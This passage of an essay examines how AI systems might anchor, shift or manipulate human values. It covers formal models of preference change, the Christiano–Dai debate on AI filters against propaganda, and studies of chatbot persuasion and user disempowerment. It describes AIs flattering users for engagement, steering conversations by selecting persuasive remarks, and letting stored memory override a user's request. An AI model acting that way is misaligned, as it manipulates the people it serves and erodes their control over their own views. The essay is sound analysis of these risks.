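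This complicates the usual view that anchoring keeps people as they were. Joan's 1985 self might have wanted above all for her children to go to good universities, but she might also have hated the beliefs they came home with.

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider an AI that checks the person's current preferences at every step and plans ahead using them. It still talks Derek into poetry, but it stops pushing once he is miserable. It also keeps showing conspiracy theories to Bob after he has been influenced. Frequent updates help only people who dislike where the AI has led them, not those who have come to like it.

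### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two. The table shows how each would affect Derek, and how each would affect Bob if he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet |
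| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person as he is now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
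| Privileged reward | One version of him that the designers consider correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of him, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The natural-shifts objective is the most obvious repair for an anchor. It lets the standard change as the person's preferences would have changed without the AI, so Joan's anchor could reflect the influence of her friendship with Peter. But it would also reflect the influence of the fellowship, since the recruiter was going to write to her anyway. The objective also rules out using an AI to become better than one would otherwise have been, which is what a good therapist helps people do.

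ParetoUD stands for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{noop})$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score by the standards of cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{noop}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. The AI must choose a policy that passes this test, and it may not pick one if another passing policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

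Most people's possible selves agree less than Taylor's do. With this objective, Joan's AI wouldn't move her savings or send the letter, because the Joan of 1985 objects to both. It might be able to do very little for her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either produces undesirable influence in some case or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing.

One of their arguments suggests that a ninth objective wouldn't be enough either, because no general formula would be. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The numbers in her case are identical to those in Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob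 alone can't get both results from a formula that only uses those numbers. Keswani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from people's changing answers about kidney patients, since a developer has to know why an answer changed before choosing a remedy.

The two cases look identical only because the description leaves out everything important, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues largely accept this objection, but they doubt that anyone could reliably put all the morally relevant facts into the scores.

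All of these cases are tiny, so they prove that the failures can happen but don't show how common they would be. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function and how the person moves between them. They think this strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect information. A more serious gap, at least for anchors, is that a person in the model can't directly express preferences about how she changes. The model therefore can't include Joan's rule against making money decisions while grieving, though such rules looked like one of the better things to anchor.

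### What others have added

*Constructive Alignment* builds on this model and agrees that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. It proposes letting the AI improve the person's wellbeing, within limits on how the AI may change her. One limit caps the conflict between layers of her preferences, such as her passing wants and her lasting commitments. Another, called reflective endorsement, requires that she not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when she looks back from her final state. Bob would meet both limits if he ended up a contented conspiracy theorist, so the proposal depends heavily on its separate limits on manipulation.

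The problem also exists for groups. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that a group might be easier for an AI to satisfy if its members wanted similar things, which would give the AI a reason to make them more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which studies language models that learn from people's preferences and also influence them, argues that personalising AI for each person only replaces one big echo chamber with many small ones.

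An AI can become anchored to a person's earlier preferences without anyone choosing that. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) studies assistants that remember their users, and describes cases where an assistant let what it had accumulated about a user override her current request without her permission. Some of the evidence comes from selected public reports of everyday use, which can't be used to estimate how often this happens. In the paper's experiments, models differed in how much authority they gave to what they remembered.

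### A population that lags behind

Carroll and colleagues' cases show which way an anchored AI pushes, but they don't give a size for the effect. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, offer a way to estimate one. In their model everyone has a personal AI, and three things move over time. *V* is what a person values, *M* is her AI's picture of what she values, and *E* is the set of values that would serve her best in her present surroundings. Each is a list of numbers, one for each value. At every step they change as follows:

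$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t)$

$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t)$

The first equation is the one that refreshed Joan's anchor, with $\lambda$ in place of *r*. In the second, *w* is how quickly she learns from her surroundings, and $\alpha$ is how strongly her dealings with the AI pull her back towards its picture of her. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength", which they admit isn't a standard term, and "pull" is clearer. Their simulations add a small random movement and a drift towards the average of one's neighbours. When everyone faces the same surroundings, the influence of neighbours cancels out across the population, so we can ignore it here.

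Now let the surroundings change at a steady speed *v*. After a while the person and her AI move at that speed too, each some distance behind. For the AI's picture to move at speed *v*, the first equation requires

$V - M = v/\lambda$

For the person to move at speed *v*, the second requires $w(E - V) - \alpha(V - M) = v$. Putting the first result into this gives her lag behind her surroundings:

$E - V = \dfrac{(\alpha + \lambda)v}{\lambda w}$

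With Tomašev and colleagues' usual settings, $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, and a drift of $v = 0.002$ per step, the lag is 0.08, or 40 steps. Without any pull from the AI, it would be 0.04, or 20 steps. If her AI updates its picture of her ten times more slowly, with $\lambda = 0.01$, the lag rises to 0.44, or 220 steps. No one has specified how long a step is, but if it were a month, 220 steps would be more than eighteen years.

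The AI multiplies her lag by $1 + \alpha/\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull and $\lambda$ is the refresh rate. A weak pull can therefore do more harm than a strong one if the AI updates its picture of her much less often.

She may not notice that the AI is holding her back, because the distance between her and its picture of her is $v/\lambda$, which doesn't depend on the pull. However strong the pull is, the AI seems to understand her equally well. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an AI less when its picture of them is wrong, and set the probability of use at $e^{-5(V-M)^2}$. Even with $\lambda = 0.01$, she uses it 82% of the time. They call this a "trust trap". It gets worse if the AI flatters her, because she then underestimates how out of date its picture is.

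With steady drift, any increase in the pull provably makes the combined performance of the person and her AI worse, so the best fixed setting is as close to zero as possible.

The three behaviours that Joan's AI might show fit into this model differently. An AI that only declines to help with her new values doesn't pull on her, so $\alpha$ is zero and she lags by the ordinary 0.04. But whatever she has delegated suffers, because with $\lambda = 0.01$ the AI acts for her on a picture of her that is 0.24 behind her surroundings. An AI that goes on acting on her old values has a similar effect in the model. An AI that shields her from new influences does worse than the basic equations suggest. In an extension, Tomašev and colleagues let the AI filter what she learns about the world, so she sees a blend of her real surroundings and its picture of her. If the blend is half and half, her lag at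 the normal settings rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

### An anchor that never moves

Tomašev and colleagues' formula breaks down when $\lambda$ is zero, because it divides by $\lambda$. But this is the anchor in Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman, so it is worth working out. The AI's picture stays at its starting point $M_0$ forever, and the person's values change at each step by

$\alpha(M_0 - V) + w(E - V)$

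If she has settled into a steady speed *c*, this expression must equal *c* at every step. As *E* moves by *v*, *V* moves by *c*, and the expression only stays constant if $wv = (\alpha + w)c$. So

$c = \dfrac{w}{\alpha + w}\,v$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, her values move at a third of the normal speed. An anchored population changes, but it falls further behind its surroundings with every step. Over 1,000 steps, the surroundings move by 2, the full width of a scale from −1 to +1, while the population's values move by about 0.67.

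Suppose a person's surroundings change once and then stay the same. If the anchor to her earlier preferences is never updated, she moves a third of the way to the new position and stops, because the anchor's pull doesn't weaken. If the anchor is updated at any rate above zero, she eventually gets all the way there. When the updates are very slow, the two cases may look alike for a long time.

### Sudden changes

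Values sometimes shift quickly. British opinion on the slave trade moved a long way within a few years, and a war or a new technology can change what people need from one another even faster. Tomašev and colleagues simulated such a shift by moving the best values by 0.8 in a random direction and counting the steps until people were doing at least 90% as well as before. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger. It became very slow when $\alpha$ was above about 0.25 and $\lambda$ was below about 0.1, but faster updating removed much of the delay.

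The equations help to explain this. After a sudden change, the person first adjusts quickly, until the AI's outdated picture balances what she is learning. From then on she can only advance as fast as the picture does. The remaining gap shrinks by a fraction *k* per step, roughly, where *k* is the smaller solution of

$k^2 - (\alpha + \lambda + w)k + \lambda w = 0$

Without an AI, the gap halves about every 14 steps. With an AI, halving takes about 32 steps at the normal settings and about 217 steps when $\lambda = 0.01$.

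In their most dramatic simulation, the best values jumped by 1.5 at step 30. People with a weak pull of 0.1 suffered badly but recovered fast. People with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new position and kept using their AIs, which still seemed to understand them. Tomašev and colleagues describe this group as trapped, which is too strong if it means they could never get out. The appendix proves that the effects of any single shock fade as long as all the settings are above zero. If the other settings had their usual values, the gap would have halved about every 89 steps, and the simulation stopped 120 steps after the shock. These people were probably still recovering when it ended, though that may make little difference to anyone living through the delay.

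The effect of anchoring also depends on who is anchored. When Tomašev and colleagues modeled a randomly connected population in which 10% of people had AIs with outdated information, the population as a whole tracked its surroundings about 10% worse. In a network with a few very well-connected people, the damage was much greater if those people had the outdated AIs.

### When institutions wait for people

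So far the surroundings have changed by themselves, but laws and customs often change because people do. Joan's letter helped bring about Peter's right to marry, and if enough people in her position had never written, others would have had less change to adapt to.

To include this, Tomašev and colleagues let the surroundings respond to the population's average values $\bar{V}$:

$E_{t+1} = E_t + v + \kappa(\bar{V}_t - E_t)$

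Here *v* is the speed at which outside forces such as technology push the surroundings along, and $\kappa$ is how strongly institutions follow public opinion. When people lag behind, they now hold their institutions back as well. The whole society settles at the speed

$v_{actual} = \dfrac{v}{1 + \dfrac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$

Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If $\kappa$ is 0.05, the same as *w*, society without any pull from AI moves at half the speed of the outside forces, because institutions always wait for people to some extent. With AI's pull at the normal settings, society moves at a third of their speed, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ at a twelfth.

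Double stagnation would be hard to detect from inside the society. At a twelfth of the speed, people are only about 0.04 behind their institutions, about as close as people without AI were when their surroundings moved on their own. A survey would find that citizens were fairly content with their laws and felt that their AIs understood them. Only a comparison with another society, or with what outside conditions called for, would show how little had changed.

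An AI anchored to one person's preferences therefore affects others who never agreed to it. Peter could turn off his own AI and still be unable to marry, because his neighbours' AIs had slowed the change in the law.

### A pull that is always good

These figures depend on the model's assumptions, some of which exaggerate the danger. Everyone in the simulations owns an AI with the same settings, and nobody is born or dies. In reality, American opinion on same-sex marriage would have kept moving as younger cohorts replaced older ones, even if no adult had changed their mind. Tomašev and colleagues say their results apply only within a generation. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ for a real assistant, so the 0.08 and the 0.44 illustrate how the settings interact and aren't forecasts.

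They also experiment with a pull that weakens when the person falls behind, which belongs with other designs for more flexible anchors.

The model's most important assumption is that people's values should move towards their surroundings, *E*, so it treats every step in that direction as an improvement and anything that slows people down as a drawback. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, mentioning the erosion of human rights protections as a change that people would do well to resist, and accept that holding on to earlier preferences might protect against some catastrophes. But the equations don't distinguish good changes from harmful ones, and nobody in the simulated population is trying to manipulate anyone.

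The proof that the best pull is close to zero follows almost directly from this, because the model includes nothing that an anchor could protect people from. If *E* stood for what the recruiter wanted Joan to believe, the same equations would hold and she would still lag behind *E* by 0.44, but she would be glad of the whole lag.

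## Whether an AI can tell moral growth from capture

Equations like these give Joan's AI no way to tell Peter from the recruiter. If the AI could tell them apart, it could send the letter and hold back the savings, and nobody would need to pick an anchor date. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the researcher Nora Ammann sets this as a goal for AI in general, which should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. An AI that met both conditions would avoid most of the objection from moral progress.

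### Filters that read your letters first

In 2021 Christiano wrote a story in which AIs run more and more of the world, and people lose control of it while everything still looks fine to them. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked him why the people in the story don't go collectively insane first, with nations, political factions and individuals all aiming AI-written propaganda at each other. Christiano answered that people's AIs are still good enough to shield them from most of the propaganda.

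That answer worried Dai too. He feared that people who couldn't tell "value drift" from philosophical progress would ask their AIs to protect them from drift, and that the AIs would then block progress as well.

Christiano imagines several layers of protection. People ignore messages from most strangers, and strangers who want to be read put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so that they are penalised if a message is harmful. Before Paul reads a message, his AI reads it and tells him what effect the sender intends. Christiano compares this to computer security. Protecting people this way may be too hard for our civilisation, but he doesn't think it is especially hard in principle.

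His reason is that attack and defence take similar skills. Suppose the recruiter's AI drafts a thousand letters to Joan and sends the one most likely to convert her. To choose it, the AI must predict how she would react to each letter, and an equally capable AI on her side can make the same predictions. Recognising a manipulative letter therefore takes about as much skill as producing one. Christiano admits that the defender has to guard against every line of attack while the attacker needs only one, but he thinks the defender also has advantages, such as being able to ignore people.

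Dai asked what the defending AI would say. Suppose an attacker tells his AI to keep talking to Paul in the attacker's name until Paul believes some ideology and starts spreading it, while avoiding anything that looks hostile. Each message would read like part of a normal conversation about morality.

Dai tried to design a filter in which Paul's AI would model what Dai would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign of manipulation. But people sometimes change their minds in directions nobody expected, so the model would have to predict that too. If it couldn't, Dai's own AI might warn him that Paul's AI would flag a new idea, and ask whether he still wanted to mention it. Many people would keep quiet. Moral progress would then depend more on what the filters could predict and let through than on what people thought. People would also struggle to improve the filters together, because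 anyone who suggested a change might be part of an attack.

This is a serious problem for moral reformers in particular. A filter based on how Britons normally talked in 1780 would have flagged an abolitionist as very suspicious.

Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects and ignore who sent it. Let *X* be the judgement that Joan would reach after ideal deliberation, *X′* the judgement she actually reaches, and *X″* her AI's best guess about *X* once it has heard *X′*. If *K* is everything the AI knew beforehand, then

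$E[X'' \mid K] = E[X \mid K]$

On average, the AI's guess stays where it was. A sender who knows no more than the AI can change what Joan says, but he can't predict which way the AI's guess will move.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Say the AI gives a 30% chance that Joan would endorse the fellowship after ideal deliberation. If the recruiter's letters win her over 90% of the time whether she would or not, her enthusiasm tells the AI nothing and its guess stays at 30%. Now say it also gives a 30% chance to Peter's view, but ten years of his conversation win her over 80% of the time if the view would survive ideal deliberation and 20% of the time if it wouldn't. When she comes round, the AI's guess rises to

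$\dfrac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.63$

So the AI learns from Peter's influence and ignores the recruiter's, as we wanted. Unfortunately, this result depends entirely on the 80% and 20% figures. To estimate them, somebody has to know which moral views survive ideal deliberation, and Christiano concedes that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation.

### Errors that nobody can catch

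Dai worried mainly that an AI could steer a normal-seeming conversation about right and wrong towards a chosen conclusion. Christiano suggested a simple version, in which the attacker's AI generates several remarks a person might naturally make and always picks the one that pushes hardest towards that conclusion. No single remark gives it away, but a defender should notice after a while that they all push in the same direction. If ordinary remarks push by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the strongest of ten pushes by about 1.5 on average. Four remarks chosen this way would push by a total of about 6, while four ordinary ones would rarely total more than 4.

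This calculation assumes that honest conversation doesn't, on average, move people's views in any one direction. But if a view is right, honest conversation may repeatedly move people towards it, as Peter's did. Joan's AI sees steady movement in both cases and has to decide whether somebody is selecting the remarks or the arguments are good. The attacker's AI can tell because it saw the remarks it discarded.

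Christiano thinks this can happen only when the right conclusion depends on something other people know but Joan and her AI don't. Dai described a harder case, in which the conversation persuades Joan of a false philosophical claim and neither she nor her AI can detect the error. He thinks they could rule out such an error only if somebody had already worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions in philosophy.

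I think Dai wins this part.

Joan's AI, being equally skilled, can predict that a letter will convert her, but that skill isn't enough to determine whether the conversion is a mistake. The question is easy to settle when the letter relies on a false claim or a threat, because the AI can explain the error or help her deal with the threat. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but there is no comparable way to check an argument about what people owe their parents.

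Training may not fix this either. If developers reward an AI for moral arguments that professional philosophers rate highly, it learns to persuade philosophers. Even without an attacker, such an AI could mislead Joan by arguing convincingly for a wrong conclusion.

The exchange more or less ended there. Christiano hoped people would put off the hardest moral questions until a safer time, but worried they would keep arguing about them and tell their AIs not to interfere.

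### Four tests and four people

An AI that can't check a moral conclusion might still have other ways to tell moral growth from capture. It could ask whether the person's earlier self approves of the change, whether their later self does, how the change came about, or what the person would choose under better conditions.

Consider how these tests would treat four people:

- The Virginia planter turns against slavery by 1840. A boycott has cost him customers, his minister has shamed him in front of the congregation, and a man who escaped from him has published an account of the plantation.
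- Joan joins the fellowship.
- Ruth grew up in a strict church. At 26 she starts to suspect that something is wrong with it, reads its critics in secret for three years, and leaves.
- Colin talks every evening to a chatbot that a company has tuned to keep him talking. It tells him that he is unusually perceptive and that his impatience with his ageing father is self-respect. After a year he believes that nobody owes their parents anything.

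Most readers will probably see moral growth in the planter and Ruth, and capture in Joan and Colin. Ruth's old congregation would disagree about Ruth, so marking the tests this way relies on our own moral views.

| | Earlier self's approval | Later self's approval | Quality of the process | Better conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planter | Capture | Growth | Unclear | Probably capture |
| Joan | Capture | Growth | Capture | Capture, if asked before she joins |
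| Ruth | Capture | Growth | Growth | Probably growth |
| Colin | Capture | Growth | Unclear | Capture |

### Asking the person, before or after

Each of the first two tests gives the same result for all four people. Before the change, all four would have been appalled to hear how it would end, and afterwards all four are glad of it. Each test is right about two of them, but only because it would give the same result for anyone who had changed her mind completely.

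Asking for approval in small steps doesn't rescue the first test, because Colin would have approved of each evening's conversation.

The later self's approval looks more useful if the AI waits, since people do leave cults and regret joining. An experiment on chatbots suggests the wait might have to be long. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

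Ratings that started low rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 right after the conversation and to 4.7 two weeks later. Those that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Ratings in the comparison conversations barely moved. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

The participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That is plausible, but asking them directly would have given better evidence. The chatbot had chosen which way to push people's judgements by a rule that ignored which judgement was right, and people kept their new judgements for at least two weeks.

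Regret is informative when it appears. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The classifiers found signs that a user had acted against her own values in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that she had adopted a distorted picture of reality in 0.048%. They found no cases in which a user had actually made value judgements that weren't her own.

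That last result may mean that such cases are very rare, or that the classifiers missed them. The classifiers relied on signs such as regret and resentment, and someone whose values have changed completely has nothing to regret. Sharma and colleagues warn that a lack of signs doesn't show that nothing happened. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harms, so Colin's approval would be weak evidence in his chatbot's favour.

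Other people could judge the change instead. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), participants read stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and voted on whether each had become wiser. Outsiders haven't been through the change, so they don't share the convert's enthusiasm. But an AI wrote the stories from prompts designed to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. A good enough writer could make the convert's move to the fellowship seem like one too.

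### Looking at how the change happened

Ammann judges a change in values by how it happened, not by which values the person ends up with. Her examples all concern jazz, so that moral views don't sway anyone's judgment. Daniel falls asleep at a friend's concert but suspects that he is missing something valuable, so he spends weeks listening until he loves jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate because he directed the process himself and could have slowed it, stopped it or turned back at any point. She calls Elsa's illegitimate because the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do the same.

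Ruth's change is clearly growth by this standard. Like Daniel, she began with an inkling and followed it at her own pace. Joan's recruiter chose the timing and hid his method, so her change counts as capture, although she was freer than Elsa.

Colin's case is harder to judge, because he could have closed the chatbot on any evening and nobody lied to him about his father. Ammann describes a similar case, in which Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it. She finds Finley's change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, because the system never coerces anyone but may serve the company's profits and exploit compulsive habits.

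The planter is the hardest case for Ammann's test. He didn't seek a new view of slavery, and he couldn't have called off the boycott or the sermon. If legitimate change has to be self-directed, his change looks doubtful, and so does much of the history of abolition. Ammann accepts that her test will rule out some good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow direct the process. But she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse. She also presents self-direction as a starting point and hopes to test it against parenting and education, where adults shape children's values without the children having chosen it.

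Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, also judges the process, but by whether people learned from it. If a change reduced their biases or came from trying a new way of living, that is a reason to think it was progress. This test handles the planter's case better. The boycott made it costly to ignore what he had been ignoring, and the escaped man's account gave him evidence he had every motive to avoid. But to apply the test, an AI would have to recognise bias, and in 1820 the planter would have said that the abolitionists were the biased ones. The fellowship would also describe itself as an experiment in living.

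Writing down any such test creates another problem. Ammann builds on Nguyen's idea of "value collapse", in which explicit measures narrow what people notice. Once a school judges students by their grades, it gives less attention to curiosity and so is less likely to discover that grades don't measure it. An AI that checked every change for self-direction could similarly overlook a kind of growth its designers had never come across, and the people relying on it might never find out.

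### What the person would choose under better conditions

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) offers the most practical version of the fourth test. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" for a choice if someone has shown her all the relevant publicly available information and she has had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is. A statement counts as manipulative if it tends to move her away from the choice she would endorse in those conditions. Applying this test doesn't require knowing what the speaker intended or what is good for her. Tarsney doesn't assume that she reasons well, because he wants conditions that researchers could put people in.

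He defines deception the same way for beliefs, so persuasion that goes too far can count as deception. Suppose Joan thinks a claim is 50% likely and would settle on 60% in semi-ideal conditions. A message that takes her to 90% moves her in the right direction but leaves her 30 points away from 60% instead of 10, so it deceives her.

This test works well for Colin. If he saw reports that the chatbot praises thousands of other users for their unusual perceptiveness, and spent a few weeks away from it, he would probably want to visit his father. The test also works for Ruth if three years of reading both the critics and the defenders of her church is enough. But a believer might reply that the most important evidence comes through prayer and isn't publicly available.

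Joan's verdict depends on when the AI asks. In 2004, accounts by former members would probably have put her off the fellowship. In 2005, she might read the same accounts as proof that the world persecutes the fellowship. The AI has to decide which version of Joan to put in semi-ideal conditions, so it still needs something much like an anchor date.

The planter probably fails the test if the AI asks him in 1820, because he could read every pamphlet on both sides, think for a year and still defend slavery. John Newton's years on slave ships hadn't turned him against the trade, so more information and time don't seem to be what was missing. If the planter would still have endorsed slavery in semi-ideal conditions, the test counts the boycott and the sermon as manipulation.

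Testing one AI model properly would take thousands of hours of human work, so Tarsney proposes two measures that take less work. One is "defensive systems", AIs that add context to what other AIs write. The other is a rule that AI-written content must come with the name of the model, the prompt and the full original output. The second would help Joan a great deal if the recruiter had used an AI, because she could read his instruction to win the trust of a bereaved woman with savings, and her own AI wouldn't need any view about religion. The rule wouldn't cover letters he wrote himself.

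### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Participants in deliberative polls have already had something like the information and time that Tarsney asks for. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then ask for their views again. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use the resulting shifts in opinion as a standard for judging how AI influences people. If conversations with a model shift opinion the way deliberation does, they count that as a preliminary reason to think the model's influence is acceptable.

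The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, and recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and rated them again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic. The rest talked about travel, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of using a chatbot. The models were popular ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and were not instructed to persuade anyone.

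The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed the topic said their views had changed. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, on American policy questions (*p* = 0.02) and on questions about how chatbots should behave (*p* = 0.01). Average opinion among people who talked about travel showed no sign of this (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26).

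The six models influenced people in much the same way, although participants liked some much more than others and rated GPT-5 lower than the rest on most measures. How much someone enjoys a conversation therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it affects her opinions, which is another reason not to rely on Colin's approval.

The models and the polls differed in their effects on polarisation. Deliberation in the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer by 0.31 points on average, while talking to a model left the gap about the same. The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and widened by about 0.1 after conversations with a model, though the difference from the travel group could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than human opponents to tell users what they want to hear, but they haven't tested this.

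The agreement is mildly reassuring because it suggests that, by default, these models weren't pushing the public toward views it wouldn't have reached through informed discussion. It is much weaker evidence about any particular person, because an average can move in the right direction while many individuals are flattered or misled. It also doesn't show that the models changed minds by the same means as informed discussion does. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against training models to match the polls. A model could match them on all 65 proposals and still manipulate people about something else, especially if someone told it to.

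Disagreement wouldn't prove manipulation either, since a model might have information that the briefing materials left out. Experts have to choose what goes into those materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues excluded immigration because the relevant information had changed too much within a few years.

More than half of the proposals concern chatbots, and most of the others concern taxes, benefits, energy and voting rules. On these questions, most participants probably share many of the underlying values and disagree about what would work. Slavery was different. A deliberative poll of Virginia's voters in 1820 would have had no enslaved people in its small groups, and its briefing materials would have come from experts the voters respected. An AI that matched the poll's results could have passed the benchmark and left the planter's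 views unchanged.

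## Anchors that leave room to change

An AI that can't reliably tell moral growth from capture might still allow more growth than capture. Growth is often slow and can usually hold up when the person reconsiders it, while a manipulator tends to want something by a certain date. Several designs try to use such differences by letting the anchor move but making it hard for anyone except the person herself to move it.

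### Trusting tomorrow's self

In the daily arrangement from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, today's Joan judges only the next 24 hours and leaves the rest to whomever she trusts. Her choice can be as mundane as picking a possible Joan of tomorrow who has eaten dinner over one who has missed it. Her AI then predicts whom that Joan would pick for the day after, and continues down a long chain of increasingly wise people. It chooses what to do now based on how much the last person in the chain would like the result.

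This mostly doesn't require the AI to forecast moral opinion decades ahead. The AI can be fairly sure that any future version of Joan will want to be safe and have some influence, so it works on that and waits for her to decide the rest. It also gains nothing by making people easy to please, because the person who judges a possible future is never one of the people living in it.

The arrangement allows a great deal of gradual growth. The Joan of 1985 only has to approve of the next day's Joan, who has spent one more day in an office with Peter, and never of the Joan of 1995. Sudden growth is harder to accommodate. The atheist whom Michelangelo's *Pietà* converted on a trip to Rome might have been alarmed that morning by the convert she would become.

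Small approved steps can also end in capture. Suppose Joan's view sits on a scale from 0 to 1, and she trusts any successor who differs from her by no more than 0.001. If her view moves by that amount each day in a random direction, after ten years it will typically be about 0.06 from where it started. If a recruiter pushes every step the same way, she crosses the whole scale in 1,000 days without having a reason to object on any single day. Peter's influence also pushes in one direction, so the AI can't simply forbid steady movement.

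One bad day could be enough too. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Joan trusts a successor whom somebody has captured. Over the twenty years from 1985 to 2005, the chance that this never happens is

$0.9999^{7300} \approx 0.48$

*Eliciting latent knowledge* replies that people already run this risk. Everyone makes daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hopes the result will be good. Christiano has called a yearly version of the arrangement a bit scary, but not really worse than how we each plan the next year now.

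The point about errors seems fair, but in ordinary life people often recover from them. If a captured Joan had a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovering each day, she would be captured only about 9% of the time in the long run. But under stepwise deference, the captured Joan chooses the next Joan, and she will choose one who stays in the fellowship. A patient manipulator would therefore work hardest on keeping people from leaving.

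Joan can also let someone else decide. In the spring of 2004, she might have left the choice to one of her grown children until her grief eased. A recruiter who found out would try to get her to pick the recruiter instead.

The remedy for the paperclip advert was to compare the viewer with the people she would have become after other adverts. This assumes that subtle manipulation is rare unless someone is attempting it. The remedy works well in the recruiter's case. In 2004 Joan might have opened any of a hundred letters without minding which. If only three of those hundred possible Joans end up in the fellowship, the AI treats the fellowship as a fluke and gives those three little say.

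But in 1985 she didn't mind which desk she got either. If her employer had put her next to someone else, she would probably have disapproved of homosexuality for many more years, as most Americans did. The version of Joan who sat near Peter is therefore also a fluke, and the remedy discounts her views for the same reason. It favours whatever a person would typically have come to think, so it works against anyone whose views improve earlier than most people's.

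*Eliciting latent knowledge* uses air to describe a related problem. If most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad, averaging over all of them would make madness look like the right conclusion. The paper proposes giving extra weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. That works for air, but in the social conditions Joan was used to in 1985, gay men hid. The AI would also have to work out what the recruiter might have written instead, and it is unclear whether an AI could do this.

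### Anchoring the rules for changing one's mind

Joan's rule against making decisions about money while she is grieving would have blocked the transfer in the summer of 2004, but it does not specify what she should believe. An AI anchored to rules like this one can go along with any conclusion she reaches, provided she reaches it in a way she accepted beforehand. Christiano has similarly suggested that people decide in advance which influences they want to be open to.

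*Constructive Alignment* gives the idea a formal shape. It uses the term "meta-preferences" for limits on how an AI may change a person, which hold whatever else the AI is trying to achieve. It also divides preferences into four layers: passing wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and abstract values. The limit on conflict between layers is

$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \leq \varepsilon$

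where $D_t$ is how much the layers disagree at time *t*, $\gamma$ (at most 1) reduces the weight of later conflict, and $\varepsilon$ is the most conflict allowed in total. The limit makes good sense for a man who takes on extra work to support his family and then never sees them. His practical goal has begun to undermine the commitment it was supposed to serve, and he would do well to change it.

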